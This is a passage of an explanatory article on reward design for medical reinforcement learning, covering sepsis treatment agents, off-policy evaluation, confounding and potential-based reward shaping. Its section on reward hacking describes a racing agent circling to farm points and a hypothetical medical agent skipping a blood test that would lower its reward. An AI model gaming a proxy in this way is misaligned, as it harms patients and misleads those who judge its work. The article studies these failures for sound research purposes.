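# Reward design in reinforcement learning for medical AI

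## Rewards, rare outcomes and learning from patient records

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer program, called the agent, learns to make a series of decisions from numerical feedback. After each decision, a rule called the reward function gives the agent a number, and the learning algorithm adjusts the agent's behaviour to increase the long-run sum of these numbers. The method has produced strong players of board games and video games, which already define winning or scoring. Medicine has no ready-made score, so someone has to write the reward function. Reward design means deciding what that function should reward, such as survival, a better laboratory value or fewer days on a ventilator.

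Much of this research has focused on intensive care, because patients there generate dense records. *Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Decision Support in Critical Care* (Liu, See and colleagues, 2020) found 21 studies from 2010 to 2019, 16 of which looked for better drug doses.

### One patient in four-hour steps

Doctors treat sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail, with intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). In intensive care, they have to keep revising both doses. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) frames this as a reinforcement learning problem, using 19,275 patients from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care records. It divides each stay into four-hour steps. The patient's *state* at each step is a summary of the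 record at that point, built from 47 items such as age, vital signs and laboratory results. The *action* is the dose of fluids and vasopressors over the next four hours. There are five levels of each, including none, so the agent has 25 actions to choose from.

A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in each state. Liu and colleagues compare it to a clinical protocol, though a policy can respond to many more details of the individual patient. Doctors also have a policy in this sense, which researchers estimate from what the doctors did.

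The actions available to an agent affect what it can learn. When Gottesman and colleagues gave an agent control over only intubation, it recommended intubation noticeably more often than clinicians did. It had learned to identify patients who needed more care, but intubation was the only treatment it could recommend. The excess disappeared when the available actions also included fluids and vasopressors.

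The *reward* in the sepsis problem is zero at every step but the last, when the agent receives +100 if the patient survives and −100 if the patient dies. A reward that is zero nearly everywhere is *sparse*. The part that comes at the end is the *terminal reward*, and anything that comes along the way is *intermediate reward*. Added up over the stay, the rewards make the *return*:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … + γⁿrₙ

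Here r₀ is the reward after the first step and rₙ the reward after the last. The *discount factor* γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. A policy's *value* is its average return, and the agent looks for the policy with the highest value.

A discount factor of 0.99 reduces a terminal reward only slightly over a short stay, but by more than half over a long one. With four-hour steps, a terminal reward of 100 is worth 100 × 0.99²⁰, or about 82, at 20 steps (a little over three days) before the end, and about 37 at 100 steps (nearly seventeen days) before the end.

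The length of a step therefore matters as much as the discount. Most sepsis work has used four-hour steps, following a 2018 agent called the AI Clinician. Sun and Tang (2025), in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, compared steps of one, two, four and eight hours on records that ran for up to 80 hours. An 80-hour record has 20 four-hour steps or 80 one-hour steps. With a discount of 0.99 per step, a reward of 100 for survival is worth 82 at the start of the record with four-hour steps and 45 with one-hour steps.

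### Why survival alone teaches slowly

Few would dispute survival as a goal, but it makes a poor training signal. The average stay in the data of Gottesman and colleagues lasted 13 steps, with two doses to set at each, so a single number at the end is the only feedback on 26 choices. If the patient dies, that number doesn't show whether the problem was the fluid given on the first night, the missing vasopressor on the second day, or neither. This is the *credit assignment* problem. An algorithm can solve it only by comparing many similar patients whose treatment differed at some step, and the longer the chain of decisions, the fewer such comparisons the records contain. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Riachi, Mamdani and colleagues, 2021) and *Position* (Luo, Pan and colleagues, 2024) both list this problem and the need for more data as drawbacks of survival-only rewards.

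Patients also differ in how much treatment can help them. Mistakes can be credited with part of the +100 when a robust patient survives poor care, and correct decisions can be penalized by the −100 when a very sick patient dies despite good care. These errors average out over enough comparable patients, unless the records omit some of the reasons doctors treated some patients more aggressively than others. Sicker patients get more treatment and die more often, so treatment can look harmful if the records don't fully capture how sick they were.

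*Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (Rhee, 2026) studied stroke patients in Korea, using disability three months after the stroke, scored from 0 to 6, as the outcome. A model given only each patient's condition and history at the outset, with no information about treatment, explained 70% of the variation in that outcome. A reward based on the raw disability score therefore largely measures how ill the patient was on arrival. The figure for deaths from sepsis may well be different, but a reward based on those deaths has the same kind of problem.

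### Learning from records only

Medical agents usually learn *offline*, from decisions that clinicians have already made. An agent learning a game can lose a million times, but nobody can let one experiment on patients that way. Learning offline is difficult for treatments that clinicians rarely gave.

Many algorithms in this field estimate the return that follows each action in each state, written Q(s, a), and then choose the action with the highest estimate. Suppose that three treatments for very ill patients all have a true value of 20. Two of them occur thousands of times in the records, and the algorithm estimates their values at 19 and 21. The third hardly ever occurs, so the algorithm has to extrapolate from other patients, and its estimate could be −30 or 70. The agent would avoid the treatment at −30 but prescribe it at 70, so choosing the highest estimate favors treatments whose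 value the algorithm has overestimated.

*Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2018) calls this extrapolation error and explains why it persists. An agent that can act will try the overrated option, get a worse result than it predicted and lower its estimate, but an agent confined to old records never gets that correction. In one of the paper's experiments, two agents were trained to control a simulated hopping robot at the same time, with the same algorithm and the same data. Only one of them moved the robot and so generated the data, and the other did much worse in every trial.

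Gottesman and colleagues found that their agents tended to recommend minimal treatment for patients with very high SOFA scores. (SOFA, the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment, rates organ dysfunction from 0 to 24, and higher is worse.) Most such patients in the records had received aggressive treatment, and many had died. The records included no equally sick patients who went untreated, so no deaths counted against withholding treatment. The reward function did not cause the problem, since it rewarded only survival.

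Values estimated from patient records can be very optimistic. In one example, 21% of patients died, the average stay was 13 steps and the discount factor was 0.95. The doctors' policy was worth about 30, and a policy under which nobody died would have been worth about 51. A model fitted to the records produced a value of 70, which would require every patient to survive and to leave much sooner.

The usual remedy is to keep the agent close to what clinicians did. Some algorithms rule out actions that clinicians rarely took in a given state. Others penalize the agent more the further it moves from a *reference policy*, a known and acceptable policy such as the clinicians' own. Both methods limit the damage, but they also limit how far the agent can improve on the clinicians it learned from.

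### Estimating how an untried policy would do

A hospital would want to know roughly how a new policy would perform before anyone follows it. *Off-policy evaluation* estimates this from records made under a different policy, usually the clinicians' own. Two methods are common in medical research.

*Weighted importance sampling* reuses the returns of real patients and gives more weight to those whose treatment fits the new policy. At each step one divides the probability that the new policy takes the recorded action by the probability that clinicians take it. The product of these ratios over the whole stay is the patient's weight w, and the estimate is a weighted average of the returns:

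V = (w₁G₁ + w₂G₂ + …) / (w₁ + w₂ + …)

Suppose a patient receives, at each of two steps, a treatment that clinicians choose half the time and the new policy always chooses. The patient's weight is (1 / 0.5) × (1 / 0.5) = 4. This patient survives, which gives a return of 100. Two other patients, whose treatment fits the new policy less well, have weights of 0.5 each and die, which gives each a return of 0. The weighted average return is 400 / 5 = 80, although only one of the three patients survived.

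Nearly all of that 80 comes from one patient. The *effective sample size* measures this concentration by dividing the square of the sum of the weights by the sum of the squared weights. Here it is 25 / 16.5, so the three patients provide about as much information as one and a half.

The problem is worse in real records because the ratios multiply at every step. Gottesman and colleagues used a simpler measure, the number of patients with nonzero weight, and found 25 among 3,855 test patients. Those 25 were also unusual, with stays averaging 3.7 steps, compared with 13 for the whole group. Even a policy that always copied the doctors' most common choice matched only 167 patients. One of the weighted estimators also appeared to rate a policy of never giving either drug above all the others, because patients who never needed the drugs were less sick to begin with.

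Policies with a small effective sample tend to score high. Sun and Tang gave a reward of 100 for survival and 0 for death and did not discount rewards in evaluation, so the clinicians' score of 94.09 is the percentage of patients who survived. Candidate policies scored close to 100 when their effective sample was small, and their scores fell as the sample grew. A researcher who picks the highest-scoring policy will often pick the one with the least evidence behind it, so Sun and Tang set a minimum effective sample size.

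*Batch Policy Learning under Constraints* (Le, Voloshin and Yue, 2019) introduced *fitted Q-evaluation*, which trains a model to predict returns under the new policy. The model starts with arbitrary predictions. For every recorded step, the method computes a target, which is the reward at that step plus γ times the model's current prediction for the next state, assuming the new policy chooses the action there. It then refits the model to these targets and repeats. Suppose a patient received fluids, earned no reward, and moved to a state in which the new policy would give a vasopressor. If the model currently predicts 80 for that choice, the target for the fluids step is 0 + 0.99 × 80 = 79.2. Over many rounds, the final outcome affects the predictions for earlier and earlier steps, back to the first. The average prediction for the patients' first states is the estimate of the new policy's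 return.

This calculation uses every recorded step, including steps from patients whose later care departed from the new policy. The drawback is that the model's estimates for treatments that are rare in the records are guesses, and guesses of this kind caused the original errors in offline learning.

Tang and Wiens (2021), in *Model Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, compared how well the methods ranked 96 policies for simulated sepsis patients, for whom they could calculate each policy's true value. The correlation with the true ranking was 0.89 for fitted Q-evaluation, 0.74 for weighted importance sampling and below 0.3 for the value estimates from the agents' own training. The test was easier than it would be with real records, because the simulated clinicians picked treatments at random and so covered every option, which real clinicians do not. On the Korean stroke records,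 Rhee found that the agents' own estimates were 5 to 131 times as large as those from fitted Q-evaluation, so a study that reports only an agent's own estimate provides very little evidence of its policy's value.

### Proxy rewards and reward hacking

Both methods estimate a return, which is made up of rewards that somebody chose, so a policy's score depends on the reward function. If the reward is for survival alone, a score of 95 does not measure disability or pain among the survivors.

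The stroke study shows how much the choice of reward can affect the result. Under a conventional reward, based mainly on disability at three months, Rhee's agent appeared to beat the physicians by 0.0069 (p = 0.048). With an added penalty for early neurological deterioration, the apparent gain rose to 0.0101 (p = 0.0002). Rhee then subtracted from both parts of the reward the part predicted by the patient's initial condition, and the gain shrank to 0.0025, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero (p = 0.291). The subtraction may also have removed some of the real benefit of treatment, up to 27% by Rhee's cautious estimate, but adding that back would still leave a clinically trivial gain.

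Luo and colleagues ran 17,550 evaluations on sepsis records, combining ten policies with three reward designs, nine evaluation measures and thirteen patient groups. Under some combinations, policies that chose treatments at random scored higher than trained agents.

Designers want the agent to achieve the *true objective*, for instance that patients live and recover, but they train it on a *proxy reward*, a measurable stand-in. *Reward hacking* means scoring well on the proxy reward while doing badly on the true objective. Riachi and colleagues describe an example from a racing game, where the aim was to win the race but the agent earned points for hitting targets that reappeared along the track. The agent learned to drive in a circle, hitting the same targets each time they came back, and never finished. Riachi and colleagues suggest that a medical agent that also decides which tests to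 order might similarly skip the blood test that would reveal a worsening infection, because bad results lower its reward.

Off-policy evaluation cannot detect this problem if it uses the same proxy. The circling driver does collect more points, so an accurate estimate of its score would be higher. Detecting the problem requires a separate measure of the true objective.

A reward based only on survival omits much of what clinicians know, and designers can add that knowledge in several ways. They can give intermediate reward when a severity score improves. Adding reward along the way to guide learning is called *shaping*, and one variety, potential-based shaping, leaves the best policy unchanged. Designers can also give reward when vital signs stay within a safe range. A *hazard penalty* deducts a fixed amount for an action that experts have listed as dangerous in a given state, whereas an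 *action filter* forbids the action outright and is not part of the reward. An algorithm can also infer a reward function from clinicians' recorded decisions or from comparisons between courses of treatment, two approaches that *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (2026) reviews. For language models that answer medical questions, doctors can write a *rubric*, a list of weighted criteria that a grader uses to mark each answer.

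## Adding hints to a reward without changing the best policy

Designers intend intermediate rewards as hints, but the agent maximizes the total reward. If the hints add up to more than the reward for survival, the best policy under the new reward function may be a bad one under the original. Potential-based shaping, introduced in 1999, avoids this under certain conditions. It also explained some failures that were already well known.

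### The bicycle and the soccer team

In 1998 Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. Their early reward function rewarded the agent for riding toward the goal but did not penalize it for riding away. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quotes their account that the agent rode in circles around the starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 meters. The agent gained reward on the half of each circle that took it toward the goal and lost none on the rest.

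Klassen illustrates the problem with a short track on which each move earns −1 and reaching the goal earns 100, without discounting. If every move toward the goal earns an extra 3, one move forward and one move back earn a total of −1 + 3 − 1 = +1. The agent can then earn more by repeating these two moves forever than by reaching the goal. If each move back also loses 3, the two moves total −2, the same as without the bonus.

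Lecturers often pair the bicycle with a soccer player that is rewarded so much for touching the ball that it stops trying to score. The story is usually told about a simulated team built by David Andre and Astro Teller, but their paper *Evolving Team Darwin United* (1999) reports no such failure and describes a scoring system that would prevent it. Andre and Teller evolved their players by repeatedly selecting among programs, rather than by reinforcement learning, but they faced the same sparse reward. They called scoring even once "a needle in a haystack search problem", so they also gave credit for getting near the ball, kicking it and keeping it in the opponents' half.

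They scaled these credits so that each counted for more than all the lesser ones together. Getting near the ball was worth at most 0.001 points, kicking it 0.01 and field position 0.1, while a goal was worth 1 point and a win was worth 30 points more than a loss. The kicking score also had a fixed range, so repeated touches could not keep raising it. The team finished in the middle of the rankings at the 1998 RoboCup, a robot soccer competition.

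This works when the designer knows the maximum total reward that each hint can add. A stay in intensive care, unlike a soccer match, has no fixed length, so the total from a reward that the agent collects at every step has no natural limit.

### A stable patient who never leaves

Suppose a patient in intensive care is stable. At each step the agent can discharge the patient, which earns 10 and ends the episode, or hold the patient for another step, which earns 0 and leaves the patient stable. The discount factor is 0.9. Discharging at once is worth 10, holding for one step first is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, and holding forever is worth 0, so the best policy is to discharge at once.

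Now a designer who wants to reward good care adds a bonus of 2 for each step the patient is held in intensive care with vital signs in the normal range. Holding forever becomes worth

2 + 0.9 × 2 + 0.9² × 2 + … = 2 / (1 − 0.9) = 20

Discharging at once is still worth 10. Waiting one step is worth 2 + 9 = 11, waiting two steps is worth 11.9, and every further delay adds a little more, so the agent never discharges the patient. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), which covers rewards written by language models, warns that repeated bonuses can favor longer episodes in any task that can end. A milestone bonus that the agent collects only once does not accumulate, but it can still change which course of action scores highest.

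Any bonus below 1 per step would have left discharge as the best choice here, because holding forever with a bonus of b per step is worth 10b. But that limit depends on the reward for discharge and on the discount factor. With a discount factor of 0.99, holding forever is worth 100b and the limit falls to 0.1.

### The theorem

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of bonus that requires no such calculation. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its *potential*, which is a rough score of how promising the state is. When the patient moves from state s to state s′, the agent receives, on top of the original reward,

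F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The agent earns credit on reaching a promising state and pays it back on leaving. Over a stay of three steps, with the usual discounting, the additions come to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

This is a telescoping sum, so the potentials of the states in between cancel. If the stay ends at s₃ and the designer has set the potential of every final state to 0, only −Φ(s₀) remains. It depends only on the patient's condition at the start, so every course of treatment from that starting point loses the same amount of reward.

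The same cancellation works from any later state onward. If Q(s, a) is again the expected return under the original reward, and Q′(s, a) is the same quantity with shaping, then

Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s)

All the actions available in a state lose the same Φ(s), so the action that was best before is still best. Klassen derives this for the optimal policy from the Bellman equation, according to which the value of an action is the average of the immediate reward R plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state:

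Q(s, a) = average of [R + γ max Q(s′, a′)]

Subtract Φ(s) from both sides, then add and subtract γΦ(s′) on the right:

Q(s, a) − Φ(s) = average of [R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max (Q(s′, a′) − Φ(s′))]

This is the Bellman equation for the same problem with reward R + F, with Q − Φ in place of Q. With a discount factor below 1 the equation has only one solution, so Q − Φ must be Q′. The identity also holds for every other policy, so a nearly optimal policy remains nearly optimal. Müller and Kudenko (2025) point out in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that the ranking of all policies by return also stays the same.

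For the stable patient, let the potential be 5 in the stable state and 0 after discharge. Discharging now earns 10 + 0.9 × 0 − 5 = 5. Each step of holding earns 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 5 = −0.5, and holding forever is worth −0.5 / (1 − 0.9) = −5.

| Policy | Original reward | Bonus of 2 per step | Potential of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discharge now | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| Hold one step, then discharge | 9 | 11 | 4 |
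| Hold two steps, then discharge | 8.1 | 11.9 | 3.1 |
| Hold forever | 0 | 20 | −5 |

Every figure in the last column is 5 below the original, and the gap between discharging now and holding forever is 10 again.

The potential also gives guidance earlier in the stay. If we add an unstable state with a potential of 0, the agent receives 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5 as soon as the patient stabilizes. If the patient relapses at the next step, the agent loses 5, which discounting reduces to 4.5. These amounts cancel, so the agent gains nothing by letting patients deteriorate and rescuing them again. Rewarding improvement without penalizing relapse would recreate the flaw in the bicycle reward, because the agent could collect reward by repeating the cycle.

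Leaving out the discount factor breaks the guarantee. Suppose the designer adds the plain difference Φ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward and gives the stable state a potential of 12. Discharging then gives a reward of 10 − 12 = −2 and holding gives 12 − 12 = 0, so the agent holds the patient forever. With the discount factor, discharging is still worth −2, but holding forever is worth −12. In practice, a well-known sepsis reward includes terms for changes in organ-failure scores but does not meet the theorem's condition.

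Ng and colleagues also proved that any other change to the reward, except multiplying all rewards by a positive constant, may make a worse policy optimal unless the designer knows something more about the problem. Some other bonuses are still harmless, such as a bonus below 1 in the stable patient example. But anyone who uses one of these other bonuses has to show that it is safe, which requires knowing how patients move between states and what rewards follow. In medicine, that knowledge is usually incomplete.

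### How a potential affects learning

The theorem compares finished policies. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, distinguishes whether a solution to the shaped problem also solves the original from whether the shaped problem is easier to solve. The first question has good theoretical answers, but the second has them only in special cases. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) states that a bad potential can slow learning arbitrarily.

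Eric Wiewiora's 2003 paper *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* helps explain why. Many algorithms start with an arbitrary estimate for each action and correct it as data come in. Wiewiora proved that an agent with shaping makes the same corrections as an agent without shaping whose initial estimates are higher by the potential. In the stable patient's case, suppose an algorithm moves its estimate halfway toward each new result. With shaping, the estimate for discharge starts at 0, the result is 5, and the estimate rises by 2.5, to 2.5. Without shaping, the estimate starts at 5, the result is 10, and the estimate also rises by 2.5, to 7.5.

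A potential is therefore an initial guess about a patient's prospects. The ideal guess would be the true value of each state under the best policy. For the stable patient, that value is 10. With a potential of 10, discharging earns 0 and holding earns −1 per step, so the agent can pick the right action from the next reward alone. The true values aren't known before training, so a prognosis is the natural substitute. medR, which uses language models to help design clinical rewards, also builds those rewards from potentials.

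*Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (Khabibullaev and Dandekar, 2026) is the most direct recent test of good and bad potentials. In its simple navigation task, agents had to cross a nine-by-nine grid through a single opening in a line of wall or lava. They saw only nearby squares, and stepping into lava ended the episode with no reward. The experiments comprised 160 training runs, ten per condition.

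One reward function gave a bonus for moving toward the goal and no penalty for moving away, as in the bicycle experiment. None of the 20 agents trained on it learned the task, and nearly all of their final policies went in loops. The bonus caused the failure, since most agents trained without shaping learned the version of the task with a plain wall.

Two other reward functions had the correct potential-based form and differed only in how they measured distance to the goal. On the lava grid, a potential based on the shortest walkable path sped up learning. It raised the average success rate over training (on a scale from 0 to 1) by 0.27 or 0.35, depending on how far the agent could see, though the smaller gain only just reached statistical significance. A potential based on straight-line distance, which ignores the lava, gave no detectable improvement, and it slowed learning on the plain-wall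 grid with the narrower view. The clinical equivalent of straight-line distance would be a severity score that improves while the patient is heading for a complication.

### Potentials that depend on actions or time

Clinical advice is often about which treatment to prefer for a certain kind of patient, such as fluids over a vasopressor. A designer can express this with a potential Φ(s, a) that depends on the action as well as the state. The shaped value becomes Q(s, a) − Φ(s, a). Because the amount subtracted differs between actions, the agent must add the potential back before it chooses. Suppose the true values are 20 for fluids and 18 for a vasopressor, and the designer gives fluids a potential of 5 and the vasopressor 0. After training, the shaped values are 15 and 18, so an agent that took the higher one would choose the vasopressor, even though fluids are better and the designer favored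 them. Adding the potentials back restores 20 and 18.

Potentials can also change during training, for example when a prognostic model improves. Sam Devlin and Daniel Kudenko showed in 2012 that the guarantee still holds if the potential is indexed by time, so that the value subtracted when the agent leaves a state is the one added when it arrived, not a later revision. The terms then cancel as before. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) relies on this result to keep improving a potential throughout training. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) extends the approach to potentials that depend on any set of variables, and also describes earlier work that applied it to problems in which the agent sees only part of the state. That earlier work matters for patient records, which never contain the patient's whole condition.

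Modern training methods often rescale rewards, which weakens the guarantee that hints leave the best policy unchanged. *TACO* (2026), a method for training language models to use software tools, rewards a model for the change in its estimated chance of success, which is a difference of potentials. But it applies the reward to groups of whole attempts and then normalizes the results, so the paper uses the theorem only to justify the form of the reward and doesn't claim that the guarantee holds for the whole system.

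### Where an episode ends

The cancellation leaves one term at the end of the stay, γⁿΦ(sₙ). If that term differs between outcomes, it can change the best policy. Suppose the agent can send the stable patient home for a reward of 10 or transfer the patient to another hospital for a reward of 8. A designer sets the potential to 0 at home but leaves it at 5 after a transfer, since the patient's vital signs are still normal. With shaping, going home earns 10 − 5 = 5 and the transfer earns 8 + 4.5 − 5 = 7.5. Setting both final potentials to 0 gives 5 for going home and 3 for the transfer, so going home is again the better choice.

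Truncated records raise a similar problem. *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (2024) shows that an agent trained over a fixed number of steps is partly optimizing the potential of the last state it reaches. With discounting, this effect is smaller in longer episodes. In the grid experiments, an episode could last 324 steps, and discounting at 0.99 per step left about 4% of the final potential. An 80-hour sepsis record in four-hour steps has only 20 steps, so about 82% would remain. The agent would then be rewarded partly for a good score at hour 80. If treatment continues after the record stops, the algorithm needs an estimate of what follows, and setting the potential to zero at the cutoff would be wrong.

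Setting final potentials to zero has a drawback. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) points out that when the only reward is for reaching a goal, all episodes that miss it then have the same return. In a hospital with a reward only for survival, a patient who nearly recovered before dying would count the same as one who died without ever improving. Keeping the original objective unchanged requires this, but it removes some of the guidance the designer wanted, and the paper's method does not set the final potentials to zero.

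The rule can also produce odd rewards at individual steps. Suppose the potential is minus the SOFA score, so sicker patients have lower potentials. When a patient with a score of 12 dies, the potential jumps from −12 to 0 and the agent receives a reward of +12. The total over the stay is still correct because the agent was penalized earlier as the patient deteriorated, but a learner that gives most weight to the next few rewards could be misled.

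Khabibullaev and Dandekar measured this effect using lava to stand in for death. Halfway to the goal, the straight-line potential gave about +0.5 for stepping into lava and at most +0.12 for a step toward the goal. With the wider view, agents with shaping died in 53% of episodes early in training, compared with 23% for agents without it. An offline medical agent causes no deaths while it trains, so these rates don't carry over, but the same jump in reward would appear in its training data. Adding a constant to every potential except the final ones turns the jump into a deduction and also causes a deduction at the last step of a successful episode. The experimenters tried this on a different problem, agents getting stuck in loops on the plain-wall grid. Two of ten agents still never learned, compared with three of ten before.

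### Faults in the original reward and gaps in the records

Potential-based shaping preserves the original objective, including its mistakes. If the reward for discharge is 10 whether or not the patient comes back the next day, the best policy may be to discharge too early, and no potential will change that. Bahrpeyma also limits the guarantee to cases where designers keep the task reward and add to it. If they replace survival with a severity score, the training signal no longer contains the original objective.

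Designers of medical AI often want to change the best policy. A hazard penalty is meant to make the agent avoid a dose even when the survival reward favors it, and a potential can't do that because its effects cancel. Khabibullaev and Dandekar lowered the potential of squares next to the lava and detected no effect on learning. A potential suits expert knowledge about which states are promising, but a judgment that some harm matters in its own right belongs in the reward itself.

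The theorem also concerns the exact value of every action, which records can't supply for treatments that clinicians rarely gave. Wiewiora's equivalence implies that a simple algorithm that starts its shaped estimates at 0 in effect assigns any treatment absent from the records a value equal to the state's potential. Suppose the usual treatment is worth 20 and nobody has tried the alternative. Without shaping, the estimates are 20 and 0, and the agent chooses the usual treatment. With a potential of 30, they are −10 and 0, and the agent chooses the untried treatment. This potential satisfies the theorem, and it wouldn't change the agent's choice if there were enough data on both treatments. The effect is harder to predict with neural networks, because they extrapolate to untried treatments instead of leaving them at their starting values. Restricting the agent to treatments that clinicians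 commonly gave removes this particular error, whatever the potential.

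## Sepsis treatment rewarded by survival and by organ-failure scores

The best-known medical agent of this kind, the AI Clinician, learned without reward shaping. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues rewarded it only for patients' survival in their 2018 paper, *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. A year earlier, Komorowski and Celi had worked on another sepsis agent, which was rewarded for survival but also gained or lost reward at every step as organ function and a blood test result changed. Researchers still use both rewards, often on the same patient records.

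### The AI Clinician

Komorowski and colleagues trained the agent on 17,083 intensive-care admissions from MIMIC-III, with 48 variables per patient and up to 72 hours of records around the onset of sepsis. Every four hours, the agent chose among the usual 25 combinations of fluids and vasopressors. The researchers grouped the patients' conditions into 750 clusters, each treated as a state, and added two states for discharge and death. They then estimated the probability of moving from one state to another under each treatment by counting how often it happened in the data. The policy with the highest value can be calculated from these probabilities.

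Komorowski and colleagues gave their agent +100 if the patient was alive 90 days after admission and −100 if not, with a discount factor of 0.99. This reward makes sense only for patients whose doctors were trying to keep them alive. They therefore left out patients who died soon after doctors stopped their vasopressors, since those doctors had probably judged further treatment futile. They also dropped any transition that occurred fewer than five times, which kept the agent away from rare treatments.

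Komorowski and colleagues built 500 versions of the model from different clusterings and used weighted importance sampling to choose one. They tested it on a second database, with 79,073 admissions from 128 hospitals, which recorded hospital deaths but not 90-day survival. The median estimate of the agent's value there was 84.5, against 56.9 for the clinicians. The agent recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than patients had received. Patients were on vasopressors 17% of the time, and the agent would have raised that to 30%. Deaths were least common among patients whose actual doses were close to the recommended ones. They concluded that the agent's choices were "on average reliably higher" in value than those of clinicians, and called for clinical trials.

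The estimate of 84.5 is easier to judge as a death rate. With rewards of +100 and −100 and no discounting, a death rate of m gives an average return of 100 × (1 − 2m), so a return of 84.5 means that about 8% of patients die. Discounting makes the implied rate lower. In the second database, 16.4% of patients died in hospital. The estimate therefore implies that better doses of two familiar treatments would at least halve deaths, although the paper notes that new sepsis treatments had failed for 10 to 15 years.

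The link between receiving the recommended dose and surviving is also weaker evidence than it looks. Very sick patients often receive large, quickly changing doses, which are far from almost any recommendation. These patients die more often, so deaths would rise with distance from the recommended dose even if the recommendation had no merit.

### The dispute over the evidence

Earlier in 2018, Gottesman and colleagues had shown that few patients receive treatment that matches a new sepsis policy throughout their stay, and that the weighted estimates can favor giving no drugs at all. In *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Jeter and colleagues (2019) examined the AI Clinician and found that a policy of giving neither drug usually outscored the clinicians.

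In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) accepted that the no-drug policy scored well but rejected the conclusion Jeter's group drew from it. They argued that the policy scored well because only the healthiest patients went without drugs. If the same bias had shaped the AI Clinician, they added, it would mostly recommend no treatment, whereas it recommends more vasopressor than clinicians gave. This difference between the two policies doesn't show that the agent's score is right. The score would still be too high if the patients who happened to receive the agent's preferred doses were more likely to survive for other reasons.

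There is also evidence that the bias affects the learned policy. In *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis*, Liu, Greenstein and colleagues (2021) found that sepsis agents tend to avoid aggressive treatment because the patients who get it are sicker and die more often. That could explain why the AI Clinician recommended less fluid, but not why it recommended more vasopressor.

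To show that the agent avoids rare treatments, the 2019 reply reports that in 513 of the 750 states, clinicians had chosen the recommended action more than 5% of the time. This is a low threshold, because clinicians picking at random among the 25 actions would choose each one 4% of the time. If clinicians choose the recommended action 5% of the time at every step, they will choose it at three consecutive steps in about one case in 8,000, and the average record is more than 14 steps long.

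The reply also describes a simulation of 2.5 million patient histories, in which the model predicted a death rate of 22.47%, compared with the real rate of 22.5%. The simulated patients received the clinicians' treatments, so this result supports the model's accuracy for existing care but doesn't show what would happen under the agent's policy.

On other points the critics' evidence was weak. Jeter and colleagues tried to reproduce the work with their own model and 5,366 patients, all of whom had received both drugs. Komorowski and colleagues objected that selecting these patients removes one of the hardest decisions, whether to start a drug at all. They also rejected an argument based on one patient's blood pressure and stressed that their work was a proof of concept, not a device ready for the bedside.

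Comparing fewer courses of treatment leaves more patients, on average, in each group. Choosing among 25 actions at each of 13 steps allows more than a billion billion courses of treatment, while choosing only at which step to start a drug, if ever, allows 14. The OVISS study, published in *JAMA* in 2025 by Alexandre Kalimouttou and colleagues, used reinforcement learning for one such decision, when to start the vasopressor vasopressin in patients with septic shock. Narrowing the decision doesn't remove confounding, because doctors have reasons for starting a drug early in some patients and late in others.

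### Survival or better numbers

Jeter and colleagues also questioned the reward, stressing short-term goals, in particular avoiding low blood pressure, for which guidelines recommend a target of 65 mmHg. Komorowski and colleagues agreed that low blood pressure matters but refused to reward the agent for correcting it. Trials had found no difference in deaths between blood pressure targets, and there was evidence that treatments that improve blood pressure, urine output or oxygen levels can worsen long-term survival. Komorowski's group wrote that doctors often give too much fluid to raise blood pressure, and that experienced clinicians warn junior colleagues against "making the numbers look good". They chose 90-day survival as the reward because it is what matters to patients.

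This is a strong argument against using a blood pressure target as the whole reward, but a weaker one against adding a small intermediate reward. It also doesn't solve the problem that learning from survival alone is slow. According to Riachi and colleagues, survival rewards are simpler and less prone to misspecification than rewards based on SOFA, but they make estimates of a policy's value noisier. Survival alone also doesn't mark any dose as dangerous, so a later version of the AI Clinician added penalties to do this.

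The reward's practical effect depends on whether doctors would follow the agent. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, asked 86 intensive-care doctors to prescribe fluids and vasopressors for patients described on a computer screen. When doctors saw the AI Clinician's suggestion, their fluid doses differed by an average of 90 ml per hour from the doses that doctors chose for the same patients without it. Adding a simple explanation made no further difference. The cases had no known right answer, so the experiment could not show whether the suggestions improved treatment, but it suggests that a fault in the reward could affect patients through what their doctors prescribe.

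### The SOFA and lactate reward

Raghu, Komorowski and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, took the other side of the trade-off. Their reward uses the SOFA score and lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues run short of oxygen. At each step before the last, the agent receives

r = −0.025 × [SOFA unchanged and above 0] − 0.125 × (change in SOFA) − 2 × tanh(change in lactate)

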